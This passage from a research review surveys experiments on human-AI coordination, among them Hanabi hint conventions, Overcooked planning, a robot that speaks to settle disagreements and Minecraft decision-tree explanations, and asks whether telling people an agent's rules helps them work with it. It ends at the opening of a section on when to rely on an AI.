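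Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. When the first two conditions hold, a lasting gap means that the partner's choices carried extra information, but not necessarily that the two players shared a convention. A partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap. In their simulations, a crude player that always played the hinted card reached +15.5 with such a partner. They therefore say that their measure can't distinguish a person who reads hints as instructions from one whose fixed habit happens to suit the partner, or from one who is gradually adjusting to the partner's statistics.

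A bigger gap doesn't mean better teamwork, either. People had the largest gap with Full, yet 61% of their games with it ended on a third mistake, compared with 26% for Intentional and 82% for Outer. This was partly because Full took risks based on the person's hints, and 15% of the cards it played failed, while Intentional almost never played a card that could fail.

People beat the literal odds by much more with the agents whose hints meant roughly what a person would expect than with the one whose hints didn't. This was also true among people who played with both kinds. Watching an agent therefore seems to be enough when the agent follows the rule people would have assumed.

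### Herding cattle with an unexplained partner

Some tasks need much less guesswork. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 62 students played a first-person video game in which a person and an agent drive three to five cows into a circle in the middle of a field. A cow stays still until a herder comes within 10 metres, then moves away.

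Each student worked with one of three agents, which walked in the same way and differed only in how they chose the next cow. One followed a rule the researchers had derived from watching people. It started with the cow at the smallest angle from its own position, as seen from the circle, then kept taking the next closest by angle. If two cows were in line, it fetched the far one first and collected the near one on the way back. In the two-herder version, it also favoured cows far from its partner. The second agent had learned by self-play, and the third had learned alongside the rule-following agent. Participants didn't know which kind they had. They played six practice rounds with the agent and then 18 that counted.

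The researchers scored how closely each herder's choices and routes matched those of people in an earlier experiment with human pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule-following agent was the most human-like and the self-play agent the least. With five cows, their scores for choices differed by 0.060. The students' own behaviour hardly depended on their partner, with no significant overall difference in choices (p = 0.18) or routes (p = 0.37). The only exception was with five cows, when students paired with the third agent made slightly less typical choices than those paired with the rule-following one.

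bin Kamruddin and colleagues conclude that people adapted well to all three agents. Their measure can't quite establish that, because it records how typical the herding was and not how quickly the pair finished. A student who ignored the agent and herded as usual would also have scored as typical. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences too.

There is no sign here of the confusion that Hanabi players reported, plausibly because the agent's movement shows what it is doing now. A student who sees which cow it is heading for can go after another one, and a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. A printed rule might still help someone plan two or three cows ahead, but it would add less than in a game where the partner's intentions are hidden.

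### Showing and telling between people

Human teaching offers a more direct comparison between stating a rule and letting someone infer it from examples. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, paired people as teacher and learner in an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect objects, some worth +1 and some −1. Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, half the teachers typed messages to the learner and the other half replayed the level while the learner watched. At the end, learners had to give the value of all eight kinds of object.

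The values followed rules of three levels of difficulty. The easiest depended on one feature, such as "blue is good". A harder one combined two, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". In the 208 pairs that finished, learners who received messages knew more at the end than learners who watched, and the difference grew with the difficulty of the rule. The regression coefficients imply that messages multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the easiest rule, 2.3 for the middle one and 3.6 for the hardest.

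Learners who watched also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. Someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good and everything else is bad. The effect was small (p = 0.045), but it suggests that people may stop looking once a simple rule fits what they have seen so far, a problem that counting examples would miss.

The teachers who demonstrated mostly just played well. In a second experiment, 75% of their replays earned the maximum score. At the middle level of difficulty, they found their job easy, while their learners found the game hard. An agent trained to score points gives its partner the same kind of example, since it isn't trying to teach. Deliberate demonstrations can convey more information. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), people who were asked to show a task visited a wider variety of tiles than people who simply did it, and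 retraced their steps 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from a simulation without people, in which one program made detours through a maze to signal to another. Once the second program had learned to read these signals, the pair succeeded almost as often as a pair that could exchange messages, although it needed more steps.

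Demonstration can work as well as telling, even when the rules are somewhat complex. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, a 2023 paper on artificial agents that teach each other, reports that demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), which used an earlier version of the human game, found the two methods about equally effective, although the values depended on shape and colour together. Learners averaged 100 points with messages and 98 with demonstrations, compared with 168 for players who could see the values directly.

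In that experiment, messages also gave no benefit when teachers saw the values but not the shapes and colours on the learner's screen. Learners who received messages from these teachers averaged 59 points, the same as people who played without a teacher. A teacher could write "top left corner is the best", but this didn't help when the next round put different objects there. Demonstrations from these teachers worked as well as ever, with learners averaging 105 points. In the second experiment of 2023, with 284 pairs, hiding the features also made messages less effective and left demonstrations largely unaffected.

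A behavioural rule has the same weakness. "Yellow means play your newest card" works because both partners know which card is yellow and which is newest. If the person couldn't see a rule's conditions, or had no word for them, even an accurate rule would be of little use, and the person might learn more by watching the agent.

The teachers in these experiments had an advantage over a written rule because they saw each of the learner's mistakes and could send a correction after every round. An agent's partner usually gets one fixed text. The learners were also learning what objects were worth rather than how a partner behaves. Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi experiment is a closer test of sharing rules, because people read an agent's instruction before playing with it.

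## Do people coordinate better when told the agent's rule before they start?

In the most direct test, ten people played Hanabi with the agents that Hu and Sadigh had trained. Each person played one game with each of three partners, in random order. One partner was the uninstructed agent, which uses both colour and rank hints to point out playable cards. The other two had trained on opposite instructions, so one treated a colour hint as "play this card" and the other treated a rank hint that way. Each person read the instruction for one of these two agents and played with the other without an explanation.

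| Partner | Mean score (± standard error) | Games lost | Mean of completed games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed agent | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, rule not shown | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, rule shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a game that ends on a third mistake scores 0. Without the rule, the ten games averaged 7.80 points, for a total of 78. All of those points came from the four completed games, which therefore averaged 19.5. With the rule, nine completed games produced 187 points, an average of about 20.8.

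The instructed agents were no easier to play with than the uninstructed one until people read the rule.

Even then, participants had to infer parts of the rule. Hu and Sadigh wrote the text for the agent, so it describes what "I" should do when "my partner" names a colour. Participants had to work out that they could get the agent to play a card by naming its colour. According to the second sentence, the agent may hint a colour at other times, and participants had to guess that such a hint also means "play". The instruction doesn't include the purpose of a rank hint.

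### Where the extra points came from

People who had seen the agent's rule scored 10.9 points more than people who played with an instructed agent without seeing its rule. Those with the rule lost only one game in ten. If they had averaged 19.5 in the other nine, as people without the rule did in the games they completed, their mean would have been 17.55, which is 9.75 points above the mean without the rule. Avoiding lost games therefore accounts for 89% of the gain, and better scores in completed games account for the rest. That remainder is doubtful, because the four people who finished without the rule may have been better players or had easier decks.

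This pattern suggests that the rule helped mainly by preventing misplays. For example, an agent that uses colour hints to mean "play" might point out a 5 by its rank so that the person keeps it. A person who takes every hint as a request to play would play the 5 too early, and the pair would lose a life.

A small change in how often cards fail can decide whether a pair finishes at all. If a pair attempts n plays and each fails with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least three failures is

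P(lost) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½n(n − 1)q²(1 − q)ⁿ⁻²

The experienced human pairs studied by Fukushima and colleagues give a rough idea of how far a shared convention lowers q. Of the cards they played, 5.3% failed. If they had played whichever card the literal hints made safest on the same turns, 15.6% would have failed. With 20 attempted plays, the formula gives a 9% chance of losing at the lower rate and a 62% chance at the higher one.

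Those figures are close to the actual loss rates of six games in ten and one in ten, but the match is partly luck, because failures aren't independent and a player with no convention to rely on would often give a hint or discard instead of playing a risky card. Counting misplays with and without the rule would test the explanation properly.

Timing may add to the problem. Fukushima and Puphal found that players use conventions most in the middle of the game. A person who loses two lives early on while learning what the hints mean has only one left by then.

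The scoring also makes the gain look larger than it would in a more forgiving task. If pairs had kept their points in lost games, and those games had averaged 12 points, the difference between the two conditions would have been 4.9 instead of 10.9. A task like herding cattle has no lost games, so knowing the rule couldn't help people by preventing them.

People who had read the rule still scored lower with the agent than its own copies did with each other. The instructed agents averaged about 23.8 points in self-play, three more than people scored in the games they completed with the rule. The instruction leaves out some behaviour that copies share, such as the agents' preference for the newest card.

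### What people thought of the agent

After the game with the rule, participants rated two statements on a 7-point scale. They gave 6.00 ± 0.24 to the statement that the agent's strategy satisfied its instruction, and 6.20 ± 0.31 to the statement that the instruction helped them work with it. Participants couldn't answer these questions about the other agents, so the ratings have no baseline. The first rating is also an impression from a single game, so it can't replace measuring how closely the agent followed its instruction.

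Participants rated how understandable, predictable and trustworthy all three partners were. The instructed agents scored higher on all three qualities when people had seen the rule. Winning could explain some of this, because nine of the ten games with the rule reached the end and most of the others didn't. But it may not explain everything, since *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* reports that the final score only weakly predicts how much people like a Hanabi agent.

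### How much ten games can establish

One more lost game would have lowered the mean score with the rule by about two points. Hu and Sadigh call the difference significant but don't report a test. Each person played once after being told the agent's rule and once with an instructed agent whose rule wasn't explained, so a test of lost games depends on the people who lost one of these games and finished the other. The totals allow either five such people, all of whom did better with the rule, or seven, six of whom did. An exact test gives p = 0.06 for five people and 0.13 for seven. The scores look slightly more convincing, since the 10.9-point difference is 2.8 times its standard error if the two sets of games are treated as independent.

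The design may also have made the unexplained agent harder to play with. With a random order, about half the participants would have read one agent's rule before playing with the other agent, which followed the opposite rule. Someone who had just learned that colour means "play" could easily have applied this to an agent for which rank means "play". The uninstructed agent is a partial check on this, because its convention wasn't the opposite of any rule participants had read. Participants still scored 8.9 points less with it than with the agent they had read about, so confusion between the two rules probably isn't the main explanation.

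People did not watch the agent for long before the game that counted, so the experiment compared people who knew the rule with people who were new to the agent. Nobody knows how many games the newcomers would need to catch up. Participants without the rule also had no other text to read. Any paragraph about hints might make people think harder about them, so giving this group a general Hanabi tip of the same length would have shown how much of the gain came from the rule itself.

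The researchers wrote this rule before training the agent, so the experiment can't show whether people would gain as much from a rule extracted from an agent after training.

The study shows that people can use a short, mostly accurate rule in their first game with an agent. It is also decent evidence that doing so can prevent lost games when misunderstandings have serious consequences. The size of the benefit is very uncertain.

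### Agreeing on a plan in the kitchen

Partners can also settle who does what before they start. *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-Based Convention* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests this in Overcooked with a system called HAPLAN. The person first states a preference, such as delivering soup rather than fetching onions. ChatGPT then lists the jobs, estimates how long each will take and puts them in order, using a fresh session for each step. The person reads the plan and can ask for changes. During the game, the agent carries out its part by fetching and delivering things, two skills it learned from human demonstrations.

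The plan, which Guan and colleagues call a convention, is narrower than the conventions in Hanabi. It lists each partner's tasks in one kitchen, so a person couldn't use it to predict how the agent would behave in another.

Twelve volunteers with little experience of the game played three rounds in each of five kitchens. They talked to HAPLAN before every round but could not talk to the three comparison agents, which were all neural networks trained with varied simulated partners.

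Agreeing on a plan gave no clear advantage in the first round. Across the five kitchens, people averaged 268 points with HAPLAN and 269 with HSP, the strongest comparison agent. By the third round the averages were 310 and 291, and HAPLAN had the highest score in every kitchen. Its lead over HSP in that round averaged 6.5% across the kitchens, less than half the 15% improvement over the state of the art claimed in the abstract.

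One volunteer's experience suggests why the benefit took time. At first the two partners took one pot each. The volunteer then noticed that they were quicker at delivering soup than placing onions, and that the agent was the opposite, so the two agreed that the agent would place onions and the volunteer would deliver. That left the volunteer waiting for the soup to cook. In the next round, the volunteer put an onion in the pot before fetching a dish, which worked well. The first plan was easy to follow but not very good, and the volunteer needed to play before they could improve it.

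HAPLAN therefore let people change what the agent would do, which the Hanabi participants couldn't. It also differed from the comparison agents in its skills and planning, and the experiment didn't include a version of HAPLAN without the conversation. The results therefore can't separate the effect of agreeing from the effect of having a different partner.

The person's check on the plan was also useful because the language model made mistakes. In tests with three requests about where to place ingredients, the version used in the main experiments produced a correct final plan 90%, 80% and 100% of the time. A version that handled all the steps in a single session did so 0%, 0% and 90% of the time.

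One conversation before play is sometimes enough. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better over time if they cooperate. One exchange with an AI chatbot before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. These players only had to agree to cooperate, which takes one sentence and needs no revision, whereas the Overcooked players had to discover a good division of labour. Agreeing to cooperate also differs from explaining the agent's policy, and participants may have cooperated without knowing how the chatbot would respond to cheating.

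### Robots that speak when partners disagree

When a robot talks during a joint task, the content of its message matters a lot. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), participants worked online, through video clips, with a robot to carry a table out of a room. The pair had to turn the table so that either the robot or the person faced the door. It was better for the robot to face the door because its camera could then see the exit. The starting position made it look quicker for the person to face the door, and the researchers kept only participants who preferred that option at the outset.

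On each turn, the person clicked to rotate the table clockwise or anticlockwise. If the robot pushed the opposite way, the table didn't move. The robot kept an estimate of how likely the person was to switch and gave way to people who seemed set on their own plan. In one condition, it stayed silent. In the other two, it could speak after a disagreement, either to ask the person to turn the table in a particular direction or to claim that it knew best.

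| What the robot could say | Participants who switched to its plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

These figures come from 151 people, each in one condition. The request did significantly better than the vague claim or silence, which didn't differ significantly from each other. People rated the robot as equally trustworthy with the request and with silence, to within half a point on a 5-point scale. The researchers couldn't show the same equivalence for the vague claim, which some people resented. One wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me".

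Nikolaidis and colleagues tried two other sentences on new participants. When the robot dropped "I think", 90% switched, compared with 79% before, but the difference wasn't significant. When it explained that it needed to see the door with its forward-facing camera, 94% switched, a significant increase over the original 79% (p = 0.024). Both comparisons reused the original group instead of recruiting a new one, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the results.

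None of the robot's sentences was a full behavioural rule. The request told people what to do next but not why, and everyone went along with it. The camera explanation comes closer to a rule, because a person could use it to work out which way the robot would want to turn in another room. The vague claim didn't help anyone predict what the robot would do. An instruction can work at least as well as an explanation for getting immediate agreement, but the experiment measured only whether people switched, not what they had understood or whether the pair carried tables better afterwards.

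Nikolaidis and colleagues also describe an earlier driving study in which people drove poorly when the car announced that it was braking. They drove better when it told them there was an obstacle ahead, and they preferred that message. Drivers could check for the obstacle by looking at the road, but the people carrying the table could not check whether the robot knew best.

### Larger studies since 2023

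As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Hu and Sadigh's human experiment. Researchers have run larger human studies, but on different questions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a trial with 119 participants in which an agent inferred its partner's strategy and adjusted to it. Teams scored significantly higher with this agent than with two others (p = 0.003), but participants weren't given any agent's rules to read.

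Another approach is to tell the agent about people's habits. In an experiment with 142 participants, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared two versions of GPT-5 in a game where partners describe things to each other. One version had instructions to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its games had shorter and slightly more accurate turns than those with the standard version (p = 0.04). Participants still rated human partners higher on every question in the exit survey. With this approach, the person doesn't have to read anything, but somebody has to know which habits matter, and the agent has to be able to follow written instructions.

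*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes an experiment that would come closer to answering this question. People would read an agent's specification, in plain language or as code, and predict what it will do in five new situations. The paper gives expected outcomes but no data.

Cost is one likely reason for the lack of repeats. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes Hanabi tests with people as expensive and hard to reproduce. It instead offers 1,000 games with simulated human players, trained on records of more than 100,000 two- and three-player games. The simulated players respond to an agent's moves, so these games can show whether the agent fits in with how the people in those records play. But simulated players can't read a rule, so testing whether a rule helps still requires people.

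## Does showing the agent's rules help people predict it and work with it?

Hanabi players take turns, so people who have read the agent's rule can think about it before each move. In many other tasks both partners act at once, and reading an explanation takes time away from the work. Paleja and colleagues studied such a task in Minecraft. In their first study they measured how well people understood the agent while watching it, and in their second they measured how quickly people built a house with it.

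The house has four levels and 89 parts, and only the person can build it. The agent chops wood, mines stone, crafts planks, sticks and tools, and puts its surplus in a chest for the person to use. It uses one decision tree to infer what the person is doing, such as building or crafting. It uses a second to choose its own next job, based on that inference and on facts such as how much wood is available. Each tree has two layers of tests and four leaves, and the job tree has a different version for each of five phases of the build. The full set of rules therefore has 24 leaves, of which eight apply at any one time.

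Paleja and colleagues wrote these trees by hand, so their results apply to short rules that are certain to be true. In both studies, all participants could also see the game from the agent's point of view in a corner of the screen, so the studies compare observation plus an explanation with observation alone.

### What people understood while watching

In the first study, 48 people watched three sessions of about ten minutes each, in random order. One session had no explanation, one had a status message such as "Craft Axe", and one showed the trees with the current branch highlighted. Every two minutes, the session stopped for nine multiple-choice questions, three on each level of *situational awareness*: perceiving the situation, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

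| Level | Typical question | Status message, compared with observation alone | Decision tree, compared with observation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the robot doing now? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Does the robot consider how much wood is in the chest? | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | What will the robot do next? | No significant improvement reported | Better (p < 0.05) |

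The live view was enough for perception. For comprehension, the tree also did significantly better than the status message.

The status message improved comprehension, which is a little surprising because it describes only the current action. This may be because some questions asked whether the agent could do a particular job under its current strategy, and a person who has just read "Craft Axe" knows that it can craft an axe. People could have answered more of these questions correctly by remembering which jobs they had seen in the messages, without knowing how the agent chooses between jobs.

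Projection matters most for coordination, because a partner has to act on what the agent will do next. Only the tree improved projection, as one would expect if people need a rule to predict behaviour in a new situation. But people could answer some of the projection questions by remembering the right branch of the tree, without predicting anything. One asked what must be true for the robot to mine cobblestone, and offered answers such as "The robot needs a pickaxe, and the human must be crafting". Predicting the agent's next job is harder, since the person must also know the current state of the game. The published score combines both kinds of question, so the gain could come mostly from the easier kind.

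The participants also had nothing else to do, so they could study the tree for as long as it was on the screen. A person building a house would have to look away from the house to read the tree.

### Building a house with the rules on the screen

The second study put 30 people in that position, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. Each person first built the whole house alone, then built it three more times with the agent, in random order: once with no explanation, once with status messages and once with the tree. Participants believed they were working with three different agents, but the programming was the same each time.

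All the participants saw an explanation of the agent's choice of job, and half also saw an explanation of its guess about what they were doing.

Paleja and colleagues found two clusters in how long people had taken to build the house alone. They called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Even the novices had some experience with the game, because the study had excluded anyone new to it.

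Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with no explanation. With the tree, they were not significantly faster than with no explanation, and they were significantly slower than with status messages. Experts took longer when they had an explanation (p ≈ 0.04), but that test combined the status messages with the tree, so it doesn't establish that either one slowed experts down by itself. Experts who saw both parts of the agent's reasoning were also slower than experts who saw only one, while the amount of information made no significant difference to novices.

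So the explanation that improved projection most in the first study didn't speed up either group in the second. Only status messages, which aren't rules, increased speed, probably because reading "Chop Birch Wood" is quicker than working out the same thing from a small moving picture. If so, the messages saved novices some effort but gave them no information they couldn't have got by watching the agent.

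The difference between experts and novices is somewhat uncertain. Paleja and colleagues divided the participants after seeing the data, and researchers who look for groups afterwards can find differences that arose by chance. They did base the division on the solo build, which came before the explanations, so the explanations couldn't affect who counted as an expert. But the paper reports separate tests for the two groups rather than a direct test of whether explanations affected them differently. Practice may also have affected the results, because people built the same house up to four times and 13 novices can't be divided evenly among the six possible orders of the three conditions.

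The tree did better in the questionnaires. Participants rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation, and they felt closer to it. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, so experts also tended to prefer the agent with the tree, even though building was slower with it. The agent was the same each time, so people must have been responding to the display or to how they played when they had it. Trust increased significantly only among the 15 people who saw the simpler version of the explanations. Ratings of how fluently the team worked together didn't change significantly.

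### An Overcooked agent that announces its errands

A hand-written agent's rules can always be stated clearly. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, instead tested explanations from an agent that had learned to play Overcooked. One part of its policy chooses among twelve tasks, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and another part moves the agent around the kitchen. The researchers could put the chosen task into words directly, so they didn't need a second model to infer what the agent was doing.

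The agent reconsiders its errand at every step of the game, however, and often changes it. In a pilot with eight graduate students, a message at every step proved impossible to follow. The final system sent a message only in certain situations:

- the person was in the agent's way
- the errand was essential for finishing a soup
- the agent had walked a set distance since its last message
- the agent had switched to a new errand

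It also waited at least six seconds between messages, which allows about 13 in an 80-second round.

These were all status messages, such as "I'm going to pick up an onion", so the experiment doesn't test whether sharing the agent's rules helps.

Thirty-eight people, most of them keen gamers, played four rounds in one kitchen. Some received no messages, some read them at the bottom of the screen, and some heard them in a synthetic voice.

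| | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Mean score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Average improvement per round (points) | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

People without messages scored about 11 points higher than people with them, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14). People with messages improved faster, but that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.09). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that messages may help people adapt to the agent, even if they don't raise the best score people reach.

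The averages allow a less encouraging reading, in which people with messages improved faster mainly because they started further behind. If the mean score covers all four rounds, a straight line through each group's results rises from about 118 to 132 points without messages and from about 100 to 128 with them. People with messages would then have started behind by slightly less than the points for one soup, and would still have been behind in the last round. The messages may have distracted them at first, or the groups may have differed by chance.

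The clearest result was that people felt a significantly weaker bond with the speaking agent than with the silent agent or the one that used text. The overall difference remained significant after a correction for testing 13 ratings. Fernandes and Sardinha think that people hear a spoken intention as a commitment, which this agent can't keep because it decides again at every step. One participant in the text group complained that in the last two rounds the agent repeatedly announced one errand and then did another. Text is easier to ignore, and several people in that group didn't notice the messages until the later rounds.

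The finding of a weaker bond may not be reliable, because only ten people heard the voice and its quality depended on their browser and operating system. The published results also conflict. Fernandes and Sardinha's extended abstract, presented at a conference in May 2026, reported no significant differences in any of the ratings of the agent or the collaboration. Both versions describe the same 38 people, so the change presumably comes from how the researchers scored or analysed the questionnaires.

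The participant's complaint also shows how an accurate status message can mislead. The message came from the agent's choice of errand, so it was true when it was generated, but the agent might have chosen something else a few steps later. A rule such as "it drops what it is doing when a soup is ready" could prepare a partner for that change, if the agent actually followed it, but nobody in the experiment received such a rule.

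### Adding the agent's goal to its messages

Another way to improve a status message is to say what the action is for. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, did this in a game where a person and an agent search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver six of them in a fixed order. The players can't see each other, and each can see only the blocks in their current room, but they can send each other messages.

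The agent always reported what it saw and did, for example "Room B2 is empty". In one of the two conditions it also gave its goal, saying "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block" instead of just "I am going to Room B3". Because the comparison condition already included status messages, it is harder to improve on than observation alone.

Sixteen people played once in each condition. They took an average of 596 seconds with the goals and 593 seconds without them. The published tests imply a margin of error of roughly 85 seconds either way, so the experiment could have missed a one-minute benefit.

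People did feel better informed when the messages included the agent's goals. On a 7-point scale, they gave 6.1 to the statement that they had a good idea of what the agent was doing, compared with 5.1 without the goals (p = 0.03). Fifteen of the 16 said the messages with goals contained about the right amount of information, while ten said the shorter messages contained too little. But adding the goals made almost no difference to how well people thought they understood the reasons for the agent's behaviour (5.9 compared with 5.7), probably because they could already guess the reasons. In this game, an agent that walks into an unsearched room is almost certainly looking for a block.

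Some of the agent's rules would have been harder to guess. If the person said they were going to check a room, the agent would leave that room alone, and if they said they would deliver a block, it would start on the next one in the sequence. Harbers and colleagues had programmed these rules by hand but didn't share them with participants, and instead warned them that the agent might not take their messages into account. If participants had been told the two rules, they would have known exactly which messages were worth sending, which could have saved the pair more time than hearing why the agent was entering a room.

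### Understanding rules without playing

People's understanding of a rule is easier to measure when they aren't playing at the same time. Boggess and colleagues tested people this way on the task-ordering rules they had extracted from teams of trained agents. Twenty people answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another, or which robots were most likely to do a task. They answered six questions using the extracted rules and six using an older kind of summary, which showed a separate flowchart for each agent.

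People answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the rules (71%) and 3.1 with the flowcharts (52%). The difference was significant, and they took about as long to answer either way. Cooperation was hard to see in the flowcharts because people had to compare several of them to find out which agents worked together. The flowcharts could also mislead people, because each one highlighted the most likely sequence for a single agent, and those sequences may not add up to the most likely plan for the team.

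The ratings hardly reflected this improvement. People rated the rules significantly higher than the flowcharts for completeness, but not on the other six scales, which included understanding, satisfaction and trust. Boggess and colleagues suggest this may be because the flowcharts seemed more familiar.

A further 21 people tried explanations that answered specific questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. People did far better with the extracted rules than with the older method on every type of question, and rated the rules higher on all seven scales. But the size of this advantage is weak evidence about how well people can predict the agents. For example, one explanation from the extracted rules listed two tasks that would come next and said firefighting might too. People then had to select every task that could come next, "based on the explanation".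 The older method never lists tasks that are merely possible, so its explanation left out part of the answer.

These results show that people can read rules extracted from learned agents and that a good layout makes this easier. They don't show how reading the rules compares with watching the agents, because every participant received a summary or an explanation.

The layout of a rule can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) presented one policy for a simulated car on a three-lane motorway in four formats: a decision tree with three layers of tests, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, and a short program of if–else statements. The policy came from a collection that people had specified, and all four versions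 described it accurately.

Each of the 231 participants saw only one format. They first watched the car drive for a minute, then watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do after each one. They then received the explanation and made the same four predictions again. Each time, they also said how confident they were. The main score measured the change:

score = Σ (c′δ′ − cδ)

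The sum runs over the four clips. δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and the dashes mark answers given after the explanation. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points. Someone who was right both times but whose confidence rose from 0.4 to 0.8 gains 0.4. The score therefore rewards people both for being right and for knowing when they are right.

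The tree worked best. The regression estimated that people with the tree made about 1.1 more correct predictions out of four than people with the ordinary text, and 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. Compared with the simplified text, the score that includes confidence was 2.5 points higher with the tree and 1.4 points higher with the program.

People rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, although it had helped them less. This preference did not extend to ease of use, where the paper reports no significant difference between the tree and the texts, and only the program did worse. The simplified text compared less badly with the tree among people who knew little about computer science, and most participants said they had no experience of it.

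A developer who asked users which format they found most useful would probably have chosen the simplified text here. First impressions can also distort opinions. Half the participants first watched a video of the car crashing, and the other half watched it reach a finish line, although the same policy was driving in both. Seeing the crash worsened people's attitude towards the agent but didn't affect how well they used the explanation.

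Trees therefore helped people predict the motorway car and the Minecraft agent, but didn't help novices build faster. One difference is that people predicting the car could stop and trace a path through the tree, whereas people building the house had to do it while being timed.

### Why understanding may not improve performance

The Minecraft studies can't show whether understanding an agent helps people work with it, because Paleja and colleagues measured understanding in one study and building time in the other. They separated the two because stopping the game to ask questions would have disturbed the building, so nobody knows how much the builders understood. Some may have had no time to read the tree, in which case it failed to improve their performance because it didn't improve their understanding.

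Even a person who does read the explanation pays for it in *attention*. Suppose that each glance at the display takes g seconds. With probability p, the glance leads the person to do something better than they would have done otherwise, which saves s seconds. The average gain per glance is then

ps − g

If a glance at the display takes one second and one glance in five saves ten seconds, the person gains an average of one second per glance. A skilled player who can already anticipate the agent might learn something useful from only one glance in 20. That player would lose an average of half a second per glance, or 30 seconds over 60 glances, even though the display is accurate.

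This fits Paleja and colleagues' results and is close to their own explanation for them. Experts were slower with more information on the screen, and novices were slower with the tree than with a short phrase. The complaints about constant messages in the Overcooked pilot also fit this explanation. But the evidence is indirect. Participants in the Minecraft study didn't report a significantly different workload with explanations, and Overcooked players who heard messages didn't report a significantly different workload from those who read them. A questionnaire after the game could easily miss a few lost seconds, and none of the researchers recorded where people were looking. Experts might also have been slower because they tried to use the extra information and changed a building routine that already worked.

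The calculation also shows why an explanation helps less when people can already anticipate the agent. Paleja and colleagues had adjusted their agent in a pilot study to be highly cooperative, and they suspect that experts already expected most of what it did. In the block-search study by Harbers and colleagues, several participants said they had assumed the agent would cooperate until they saw otherwise. They were right, so learning the agent's goals corrected few of their expectations. In Hanabi, by contrast, the meaning of a hint was arbitrary, and people who read the rule scored much higher.

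That contrast is suggestive but not conclusive, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Hanabi players had the rule beforehand, took turns and could lose all their points through a few mistakes. A proper test would keep the task the same and change how predictable the agent is. Harbers and colleagues propose giving their agent an unexpected limitation, such as colour blindness, to see whether explanations help people adjust to it sooner. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for this explanation is mainly what participants said about their own assumptions.

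Information can also come too late. The Overcooked agent announced an errand only after choosing it, and one kind of message appeared when the person was already in the agent's way. By then the best the person could do was step aside. The six-second gap between messages could cause further delay. In Minecraft, people learned beforehand how to read a decision tree, but they followed the agent's changing trees while building. People who know a rule before they start can plan around it and don't have to look it up. But none of these experiments gave the same information to one group early and another late, so the importance of timing remains conjecture.

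Finally, a person may understand the agent but have *no useful way to respond*. Several people in the Overcooked study described this problem. One who heard the spoken messages said that real coordination wasn't possible because "I couldn't tell it to act differently". Another wanted the agent to tell people to get out of the way instead of describing what it was trying to do. These comments are good evidence of what frustrated the players, but they don't show that giving them a way to respond would have raised scores.

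This can't fully explain the Minecraft results, because people there could influence the agent. Its choice of job depended partly on what they were doing, and the tree showed how. A builder who needed wood could, in principle, look up which of their own actions would send the agent to chop some. But taking those actions would interrupt the build, because only the person could build. Knowing how to change the agent's behaviour helps only if the change is worth more than the work the person gives up to bring it about.

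## Does it help to teach people when to rely on the AI, or to let them edit its rules?

The rules in the Hanabi and Minecraft experiments described what the agent would do. Rules can also describe when an AI is likely to be right, so that people know whether to accept its answer. If an agent runs on rules that a person can read, its partner could also rewrite the ones that get in the way. This would address the complaint of the Overcooked player who couldn't tell the agent to act differently.

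### Finding the cases that people misjudge

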